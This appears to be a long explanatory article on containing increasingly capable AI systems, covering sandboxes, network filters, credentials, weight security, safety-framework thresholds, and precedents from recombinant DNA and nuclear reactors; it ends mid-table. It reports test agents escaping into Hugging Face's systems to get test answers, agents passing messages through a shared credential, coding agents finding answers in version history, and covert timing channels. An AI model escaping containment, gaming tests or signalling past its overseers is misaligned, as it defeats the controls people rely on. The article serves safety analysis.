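# Timing and completeness of containment for increasingly capable AI systems

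## What containing an AI system means and when the hazard arrives

In AI safety, containment means the barriers that keep an AI system and the effects of its actions within limits set by its developer. Some of these barriers are software that limits which parts of a computer a program can use. Others filter network traffic, restrict who can use a model, or protect the files that make up the model. These barriers matter more now that developers run models as agents, which can damage anything they can reach. An agent is a model that works toward a goal by using tools in a loop. It picks an action, such as typing a command or opening a file, reads the result, and picks the next action, sometimes for hours.

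Containment here means security measures that limit what an AI system can access or affect. Developers combine it with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists security measures alongside monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour so that people can respond, and alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely. Containment is the safeguard that should still work when the model misbehaves and nobody has noticed. People who work on AI safety disagree about how complete it has to be and how early a developer needs it.

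### An agent taking a test

To test how well a new model can break into software, a developer can give an agent a vulnerable program and some tools, then check whether the agent produces a working attack. OpenAI ran tests of this kind until July 2026, when agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The technical report OpenAI published afterwards describes the set-up in enough detail to serve as an example.

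Each run had its own container, a walled-off part of a machine with its own files and processes. Inside it the agent could have a shell (a prompt for typing commands), the programming language Python, a browser and a tool for installing software packages. Packages normally come from public registries on the internet. To keep its containers from contacting these directly, OpenAI ran an internal package server, Artifactory, and pointed the containers at it. Some runs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. The rules varied by workload, and some runs were meant to have no internet access.

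The innermost barrier is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the principle as giving a program a limited view of the machine, in which it can see and use only what someone has explicitly allowed. In OpenAI's set-up the sandbox was a container inside a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer. (The word has wider uses. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, apply it to any bounded and instrumented test environment, including driving simulators and supervised field trials.)

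Network isolation is the next layer around the sandbox. Isolation means separating a system from networks, other machines and other workloads, and here it takes the form of a filter on outgoing traffic. The filter's location matters a good deal. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes sandboxes that block outgoing traffic by default, except through a tunnel back to the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication. The model can see and delete the settings that direct traffic to the proxy. Deleting them only cuts the agent off, because the network itself blocks every other connection. If the settings were the only restriction, deleting them would give the agent unrestricted network access.

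The supporting services, such as the package server, the web cache, and the logging and authentication systems, are also possible ways around the filter. The agent has to reach some of them, and some need wider network access than the agent is allowed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI later had its own agents attack the few services it had left connected, and the agents found flaws in almost every one.

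Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) are part of access control, the technically enforced rules on who or what may use a model, its weights or a connected service. The usual advice is to follow least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's set-up fell short of this because many workloads shared one credential for the package server, and agents in separate runs used it to leave one another messages there. A stricter arrangement keeps credentials away from the agent entirely. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) places them in a second virtual machine that uses them only for requests the user's policy approves, so an agent that has taken over its own machine still cannot read them.

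The last part of containment is protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are normally outside the test container, on the servers that run the model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so protecting them means restricting storage, encrypting them and keeping as few copies as possible. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research models involved into restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

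### Depth and coverage

Depth is the number of barriers that a hazard must pass in sequence, together with how independent those barriers are. For example, an agent trying to reach another machine in the developer's cluster would have to leave its container, take over the virtual machine around it, and get past the filter on that machine's traffic, for a nominal depth of three. If whoever controls the virtual machine can also rewrite the filter's rules, taking over the machine defeats the filter too, and the real depth is two. OpenAI's repairs addressed this weakness with controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

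The same problem affects programs that supervise agents. A supervisor checks each of an agent's requests for a file or connection against a policy and keeps a log. In conventional designs, it depends on the same host software as the agent's sandbox, so an agent that breaks into the host can switch off the policy and edit the log. Abdollahi and colleagues use hardware to separate the supervisor from the agent. Their design assumes the agent may already control its own operating system. On their test board, this separation cut network bandwidth by at least half, though they expect little effect on typical agent tasks.

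Testers add a second layer of containment in case the first fails. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces a test in which a model tries to break out of a container. The researchers run the container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. They had reason to expect some escapes, because the paper cites surveys that catalogue more than 200 weaknesses in container software and the layers beneath it.

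Coverage is the share of possible paths out that at least one barrier blocks. The agent in the example has other paths besides the one through the virtual machine. It can connect to the package server from inside its container, because it needs to install packages, and the server can connect to the internet. An agent that exploits a flaw in the server's software to make it fetch a web page bypasses the container, the virtual machine and the traffic filter. The server's software is the only barrier on this path, so the same set-up can have a depth of three along one path and one along another. Adding a fourth barrier around the virtual machine would not block the path through the package server.

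A gap is a path that no working barrier blocks. It may come from a software flaw, a wrong setting, or a route that nobody thought of. Pirch and colleagues write that sandboxing is effective only "if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every action with consequences outside the sandbox passes through a check. They give the example of a sandboxed tool that can call a helper program running outside the sandbox.

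Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the paths. One response is to reduce the number of paths. In the *Airlock* design, the agent's machine has two connections to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files, and the supervisor serves both. Abdollahi and colleagues still do not rule out covert channels, such as an agent signaling to an accomplice on the host through the timing of its operations. Singh and colleagues include residual risk, written *R*, among the eight elements that define a sandbox. They use it to mean whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls.

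### Six moments at which a capability can do harm

A developer who promises barriers "before the hazard arrives" could mean any of several dates. A capability can first do harm during training, in testing, in use inside the company, on public release, after someone steals the weights, or when another developer builds a model with the same ability. Different barriers help in each case.

The hazard can arise as early as training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. For agents, those attempts involve running code, so a dangerous skill and the chance to use it can appear in the same run, before anyone has tested for the skill. The training system itself therefore needs sandboxing and network isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that frontier training should for now run without live internet access,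 inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. A gap in containment also does more harm in training than in a test. *Arctic-SWE* cites work at the coding-tool company Cursor, where agents found ready-made answers to a programming test through the code's version history and the open network. With both routes closed, the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A tester can correct an inflated score by closing the routes and running the test again. If the routes are open during training, the model learns to look for answers instead of working them out, and the developer has to retrain it.

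Developers deliberately remove safeguards during testing. To measure the most that a model can do, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous requests) that protect its public products. Containment then depends almost entirely on sandbox and network isolation. More realistic tests also introduce new risks. Singh and colleagues note that connecting real software to a simulated environment could create a network leak, and that connecting real machinery adds the risk of physical damage, which calls for an emergency stop that works independently of the software under test.

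Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, can begin long before release. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that agents used internally could sabotage research or copy their own weights off the company's hardware, and that tests timed to precede public release would come too late to catch this. A sealed sandbox doesn't help much at this stage, because staff want the model to do real work. They may give it access to the internet and the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's policy, describes. Containment is then mostly access control, with narrow permissions for each task and close protection of the weights. OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring at this stage.

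Public release brings in users whom the developer does not know. Much of the harm they could do would come from the system's ordinary answers, which no traffic filter will stop. The barriers that matter are rules on who may use which abilities, and classifiers that block dangerous requests before they reach the model.

Someone who steals the weights gets the model without the sandbox, the filter or the user rules. Only protecting the weights helps against theft, and that protection has to be in place from the first version worth stealing, which exists well before release and perhaps before training ends. If another developer reproduces the model, none of the first developer's barriers helps, but the likely victims can prepare. OpenAI's incident report urges organisations in every industry to plan for coordinated attacks by AI agents as comparable abilities reach outsiders.

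Company rules have reflected these differences only in part. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. At the level called High, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys the model. At the higher level, Critical, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High ability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, for external deployment, safeguards against misuse. High ability in hacking triggers both and, "probably", safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. The prototype behind most of the July 2026 intrusion was never meant for release, so a deadline tied to release would never have applied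 to it. The following month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework and strengthening monitoring across development, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Those guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

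### Accident, misuse and search

How strong a barrier must be also depends on what it has to contain. Some hazards escape by accident. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, describes tests in which configuration errors left a route to the internet open, although the models' instructions described a simulation. An agent in that position can attack a real company's server as if it were part of the exercise. The agent has not broken through any barrier, and correct settings would have prevented the harm.

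Someone with permission to use a model can misuse it by asking for help with a crime, even if the model never leaves its sandbox. Access control addresses this kind of misuse, but a stronger sandbox does not.

The third kind of hazard is a system that itself looks for a way out. It can do this without malice or a wish to be free, as the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did when they were after the answers to their test. An obscure flaw in a package server might never matter to a program that only installs packages, but an agent that tries one route after another for hours has a fair chance of finding it. OpenAI's report warns that a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfect environment may be enough to let an agent out.

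These kinds of hazard can overlap. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent reads them as commands, so a person's misuse becomes an agent's search. Partly for this reason, Pirch and colleagues treat the model as wholly untrusted, and Abdollahi and colleagues treat the agent as potentially malicious whatever the cause. With that assumption, the designer doesn't have to guess which hazard will come. But it doesn't cover every misuse. *Airlock* offers no guarantee against an agent that abuses a remote service it has permission to use.

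### Four positions

There are four main positions on when containment must be ready and how complete it must be. The first is that containment must be complete before the dangerous capability exists anywhere, including in a training run. The second is that a developer may build containment as capabilities grow, provided the right safeguards are working by the time a model reaches a measured threshold. The third is that partial containment is acceptable at the start because use exposes its faults. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives this view some support by crediting the company's experience of releasing models in steps with improving its safety infrastructure. The fourth is that containment of a sufficiently capable system can never be complete, so safety must rest either on something else as well or on not building the system.

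## The case for complete containment before the hazard exists

The most demanding of the four positions is that containment has to be complete before the dangerous capability exists anywhere. The best argument for this has three premises.

1. The hazard searches. Sooner or later a capable agent will find any gap there is.
2. A breach may be permanent.
3. Nobody can test the barrier against the real hazard without exposing the world to that hazard.

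The barrier must therefore have no gaps when the hazard arrives, and its builders must be able to show this beforehand with evidence from something less dangerous.

The conclusion weakens if any one premise is removed. A hazard that doesn't search for gaps may never encounter a small one. If breaches are reversible, the developer can wait for them to reveal gaps. If the barrier can be tested safely against the actual hazard, the developer can start with a poor barrier and repair it during testing.

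The premise about searching applies to agents and to people who reword a forbidden request until a classifier lets it through, but not to accidents such as a wrong network setting. "Sooner or later" also doesn't specify how long the search takes, and an agent may not find in an hour what it would find in a month.

The premise that a containment failure is permanent fits stolen weights, because nobody can recall a copy, and it fits living things that multiply. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records an objection that the biologist Robert Sinsheimer raised in the 1970s, when American officials were drafting rules for genetic engineering. He said that engineered organisms would escape and that nobody could then stop them, whereas a government can halt production of a pesticide like DDT. The premise fits the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face less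 well, since OpenAI was able to repair its set-up and resume training.

### One real trial

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known version of the premise about testing. The book is about alignment (getting an AI to want the right things), but its reasoning also applies to barriers. It divides the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. In the first, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. All the safe tests therefore take place before the one whose result matters.

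The book's online supplement illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob. To find out whether Bob would be a good dictator of your country, you make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but he has no army and the townspeople could beat him up at any time. An AI in a safe test is in the same position, because it sees no realistic chance of taking over and so has little reason to try. Gradual progress from Before to After doesn't remove the difficulty, since somebody still has to generalise from one to the other.

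Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), adds cases from engineering and war. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics extremely well, but a vacuum chamber on Earth wouldn't have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

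Engineers could fix problems on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio, until a battery update in November 1982 overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact. A developer who plans to patch its sandbox after an escape also needs a working way to deliver the fix, so the patch helps only if the agent hasn't reached the systems that deliver patches.

Yudkowsky's third case, the Maginot Line, is the closest to containment. France fortified most of its borders in the 1930s but knowingly left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its planners calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more likely a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans got through faster than they expected, and France fell.

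None of this shows how likely failure is. A commenter on *Irretrievability* noted that the German attack was also a single try, and it worked. Another commenter, in the discussion of *A non-review*, pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ between test and use, but the difference may not matter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from trial and error on weaker systems, and Sam Marks expects AI systems to attempt deception before they are good at it. Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn something from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough.

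The most concrete reply comes from the reviewer in *A non-review*, who expects a long sequence of models, each a bit more capable and more widely used than the last, rather than one decisive day. If a tendency to pursue hidden goals grows along the sequence, it should cause visible damage well before any model could kill everyone. For people to get no warning at all, some early model would have to care only about takeover, identify with its successors and wait for them. A commenter answered that developers might catch and fix many such failures and still miss the last one. On this view, their monitoring gets its one real test when an AI is able to take over, and by then nobody can improve it and try again.

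For barriers, how much a safe test shows depends on the kind of gap. A firewall rule that blocks a connection blocks it for weak and strong agents alike, so a test with today's model is decent evidence about wrong settings. It is much poorer evidence about unknown software flaws, because a stronger agent may find the flaws that a weaker one missed. So the premise is strongest where containment rests on software that nobody has broken yet. (Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, could shrink that part.)

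Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop advancing frontier AI, rather than build perfect containment and carry on. They don't demand perfection, either. In an earlier article for Time, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked for "not perfect safety" but only enough to avoid killing literally everyone.

### Who has to prove it

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a policy that requires proof in advance. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines as AI vastly more capable than humans. According to the full text in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in force until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers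 can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

The ban covers development, so building a system would violate it even if the system never left the laboratory. This makes it stricter than any rule tied to release. But the text doesn't specify a test for safety or who would declare that a consensus exists. It also doesn't mention containment, so a scientist could sign it while believing that barriers will never be enough.

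Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the signatories, has done more work on what a proof would look like. In a statement published by the office of Senator Chuck Schumer, he said developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. A developer that couldn't do this would not be allowed to release its system, whereas at present a government that wants to stop a release has to argue that the system is dangerous.

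Russell's deadline has varied. In his Senate statement, it is release. In a 2026 Guardian column, as summarised in AInauten's *Stuart Russell fordert KI-Lizenzen vor dem Chernobyl-Moment der Frontier-Modelle*, he calls for licences and minimum safety standards before anyone builds the system. Only the 2026 version covers harm during training or internal use.

In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt, Russell said companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He acknowledged that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy to define for an aircraft.

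### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. If a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene or tumour virus DNA escaped, it might spread.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and the signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways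 to stop the molecules spreading. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied, despite many protests.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and most of them agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, rather than be complete before any hazard existed. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out this rule and defines four levels of containment. Work with bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed little more than lab coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating at the bench. The top level required airlocks, negative air pressure, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air.

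The participants trusted biological barriers more than physical ones. Researchers could use bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory, but had to test those strains rigorously before relying on them. At the middle of three biological containment levels, the 1976 federal guidelines required that on average no more than one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory.

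The conference judged existing containment inadequate for a few experiments and told scientists to postpone them. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The precedent therefore supports complete containment in advance only for the worst cases, and gradual containment for the rest.

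Asilomar also worked in the opposite direction from most AI safety policies, starting with strong protections and relaxing them as evidence arrived. That suited a technique whose hazards stayed roughly the same while knowledge of them grew, but when a developer trains ever stronger models, the hazard grows too. The biologists could also identify the most dangerous experiments before starting work by looking at the ingredients, such as a toxin gene. A training run has no comparable list of ingredients, and dangerous skills may appear halfway through.

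Evaluating the hazard during the pause required somebody to create it, a problem that also applies to AI. The Americans chose to create it behind the strongest barrier available. Time's *Doomsday* describes a sealed trailer in Bethesda, Maryland, behind a barbed-wire fence, where researchers planned "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses. This example weakens the claim that nobody can test against the real hazard, at least when the hazard cannot plan an escape.

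The tests may not have matched the hazard. Wright, a critic whose account appears in Grist, argues that officials chose weakened bacteria partly to get a reassuring result, and that some of the test animals developed tumours anyway. The account is hostile, but the temptation to choose a reassuring test exists wherever the people running a safety test also want to get on with the work.

According to National Academies records, the feared harms never appeared, and officials gradually lowered the containment levels. This is weak evidence for either side, because if the organisms were mostly harmless, nobody found out whether the barriers would have held against dangerous ones.

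### Reactors and their leak tests

Nuclear power is a clearer example of building the barrier before the hazard exists. A water-cooled power reactor in the United States sits inside a containment structure, usually a large building meant to hold radioactive material if a pipe breaks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria require this structure to withstand, with a margin, the pressure and temperature calculated for any loss-of-coolant accident.

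NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) requires the operator to test the containment for leaks after construction and before the reactor first runs, as a condition of every operating licence for this type of plant. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. In the main test, engineers pump air into the building and measure how much escapes in 24 hours, as a percentage of the weight of air inside. At the full calculated accident pressure, the result must be below 75% of the maximum allowed leakage, which leaves room for wear. Separate tests cover seals, airlocks and valves.

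Some of the rules prevent misleadingly good results. Nobody may repair or adjust anything between the inspection and the main test, and valves must close by their normal mechanism, without a practice run or manual tightening. The operator repeats the main test about three times a decade. If the building fails twice in a row, the operator must test it at every refuelling or about every 18 months, whichever comes first, until it passes twice in a row.

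An AI developer could copy much of this by testing the sandbox as built, before the training run, and retesting it after any major change. But reactor containment was never complete. NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* quotes a 1965 Oak Ridge National Laboratory report saying that containment "need not be absolute" and that "leak-tight" structures leak a finite amount. Since the Three Mile Island accident, emergency guidelines have even provided for venting the building on purpose, because a controlled release is better than a burst. The precedent of reactor licensing therefore supports proving in advance that leakage will stay below a limit.

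The test works because engineers can calculate the peak pressure of an accident, and compressed air pushes on a weld much as steam would, so they can load the barrier fully without melting any fuel. Nobody can calculate the corresponding load for an AI system, which would be something like the greatest skill at finding flaws that the next model could have. The amount of radioactivity that leaks from a reactor building increases with the size of the crack, but a single flaw in a package server can let an agent out with all its capabilities.

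### A number in place of "complete"

One objection to this position is that "complete" has no clear meaning without a full list of the ways a system could escape. Some computer scientists also think complete containment is impossible in principle. If either objection is right, requiring complete containment before building a hazardous system amounts to banning it.

Russell proposes a numerical limit on the risk from AI in a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He starts from the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million a year. Because extinction is far worse, he argues that its acceptable chance should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, puts the risk from AI at 10%, according to the same interview, and Russell concludes that today's systems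 are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

The figures are rough. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports Russell citing a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, ten times higher. Pichai gives no period for his 10%, so the ratio depends on how many years one spreads it over. The gap is enormous on any reasonable choice, so the exact figure hardly matters to the argument.

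Less serious harms would have looser limits. In a question session summarised in *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, Russell suggested that an AI passing itself off as a human might be tolerable once a month. He told NDTV, in *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, that governments would set the limit for each type of consequence.

To apply such a limit to containment, a regulator would first have to convert it into a limit on breaches. The yearly chance of catastrophe from escapes is roughly the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe. If one breach in a thousand became a catastrophe, a yearly limit of one in 100 million would allow one breach in 100,000 years. If every breach did, it would allow only one in 100 million years. The same limit is therefore lenient for a weak model but requires nearly perfect containment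 for a very strong one. It also has to cover the whole industry, because ten developers who each just met it would together produce a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

Someone then has to show that a barrier meets the limit, and direct testing can't do that. If a barrier survives *n* independent attempts without a failure, the standard 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. With a million agent runs a year, a yearly failure limit of one in 100 million allows one failure per 100 trillion runs, and confirming that rate would take about 300 trillion trials without a failure. Even those trials would cover only the agents tested, and the concern is about later ones.

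Engineers usually get to such small numbers by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. This requires a fairly full list of the ways the system can fail and barriers that fail independently, and AI developers have neither yet. Reactor regulators had far better data and were still slow to make a related change. In 1993, NRC staff proposed judging advanced reactors by how well they hold radioactive material, rather than by fixed rules for the building. In 2003, the commissioners refused to approve designs without a pressure-retaining building because they lacked information, and guidance with criteria for such designs came out only in 2018.

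Russell says AI companies respond that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so nobody should impose one. He answers that a nuclear plant operator who said this would get a poor reception. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, not knowing the risk is a reason to refuse the licence. Until someone learns to estimate these probabilities, a numerical limit on risk would therefore stop the most capable systems just as a requirement of zero risk would, with whatever disadvantages follow if rivals elsewhere continue.

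## The case for containment that is ready at a measured capability threshold

Most leading AI developers have adopted if-then commitments, which are less demanding than complete containment in advance. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer delays release or further training until safeguard Y is in place.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had thresholds but no such conditions, so at those companies a threshold could delay a release but not a training run.

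### Paying for safeguards when a model needs them

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the idea of having containment ready when a model reaches a measured capability threshold, and he makes the case for it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Much of his case is that strong safeguards are expensive and can make a model less useful. For example, a developer could remove dangerous biology from the training data, but this might make the model worse at the rest of biology, and if the developer missed something, it would have to pay for the training run again.

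In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. The company also reported that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay. Taking the same measures for the much weaker models of 2022 would have added very little safety.

The cost argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Karnofsky points out that strong security for model weights helps against many threats, probably including some that nobody has thought of yet. A developer therefore has reason to build it early, whatever the thresholds are. Waiting makes more sense for specialised safeguards, such as a classifier that screens questions about pathogens.

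He also argues that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the rule. Someone who expects AI to give expert help with weapons next year will expect the commitment to produce real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen will expect to pay for little more than some tests. The rule also gives a company's security staff a target to plan for. Anthropic reported that several teams, including security, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

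But the signatories still have to agree on where the threshold lies, what a test result shows and which safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that the rule is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent. He also expects many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 to look misguided after another year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he therefore argues that companies should release risk management policies early and improve them, as they do with products. That works if the policies improve faster than the models become dangerous, which Karnofsky warns against assuming.

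### From threshold to halt

Karnofsky works through the example of advice on chemical and biological weapons. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to guide a malicious person to a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. These details matter because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous in biology" without first deciding who is using it and for what.

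The next step is an evaluation, a test of whether the model is near the threshold. Testers cannot run the ideal evaluation, a trial in which novices try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They can instead use a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems. They can also have a human expert play a future model in a chat, see where novices need the most help, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The most common evaluations in 2024 were simpler, often just questions about chemistry and biology.

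An easy test is better at showing that a model is below a capability threshold than at showing that it has reached one. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much use as an expert adviser, but one that answers them well may still be far from the threshold, or may have memorised similar questions. A poor result is good evidence only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools may later improve the same model's performance.

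An easy test gives an early alarm, so it can provide a warning margin, which is the distance between the capability at which preparation starts and the capability at which the safeguard is needed. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, quantified this margin in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company designed its tests to give the alarm at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous, and it tested at least once for every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model just misses the alarm level at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. Its effective compute can then grow only about 1.5 times (six divided by four) before it reaches the dangerous level.

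A developer can directly test how close a model is to breaking containment. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model attacks a simpler, weaker version of the company's security controls. If the model gets through, the company is warned while the real controls may still be too strong for it. It is hard to know how much warning this gives, because a model that has beaten the weaker version might need much more skill to beat the real one, or only a little.

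In Karnofsky's example, a developer may deploy a model above the threshold only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store the weights only if a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. To check the safeguards against misuse, Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group that attacks them and approves them only if its attacks fail.

If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to halt. In an example from OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, and new projections show that the next model will reach the Critical level in hacking when its training finishes within six months. The company then stops training that model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk.

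In practice, a company's own leaders make this decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the leadership can reject them or act without them, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. The people who judge whether the company must halt are also accountable for what halting costs.

### When each framework requires protection

Anthropic's 2023 policy had the clearest rule on timing. It defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and each level required stricter measures than the one before. At the third level, Anthropic had to have strong protections against misuse and make its model weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. If a model was about to need stricter measures than those in place, the company had to pause training, delay release, or both. Version 2.2 of the policy, as METR describes it,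 still matched each capability threshold with required safeguards. Anthropic has since withdrawn the commitment to pause.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model to be ready by release, except for security controls, which are due earlier, during development. In hacking, a model is High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

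OpenAI's wording on halting development has changed since 2023. Under the original framework, once OpenAI forecast that a model would become Critical, it had to have safeguards in place by the time the model reached that level, and these had to bring the remaining risk down to High or lower. Without them, it could do only work that made the model safer. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read alone, this would let the company resume once it had specified the safeguards, before anyone had built them. Another passage closes most of that gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. However, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified those safeguards.

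The newer wording is stricter in one way. OpenAI has not written a standard for the Critical level, so development of a model that reaches it has to stop. OpenAI must still start work on safeguards when it forecasts that a system is likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But the testing schedule is looser. The 2023 framework called for tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version requires them before deployment, and during development only if forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

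Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also set an earlier deadline for security than for other safeguards. Google would not let a model reach a critical capability level without suitable security, or deploy one at that level without suitable protection against misuse. If the safeguards were late, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could continue without pausing either.

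Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds tracked capability levels. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, describes them as tiers below the critical levels for weapons and misalignment, so they could serve as a warning margin. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before broad release. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

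The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more to the developer. Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, requires companies that sign the code to define measurable, capability-based tiers of risk for each hazard. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so every signatory has to think about a level of danger that lies ahead. But the company's definitions of its tiers largely determine when a safeguard is due.

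| Framework | Protection due during development | Protection due before release |
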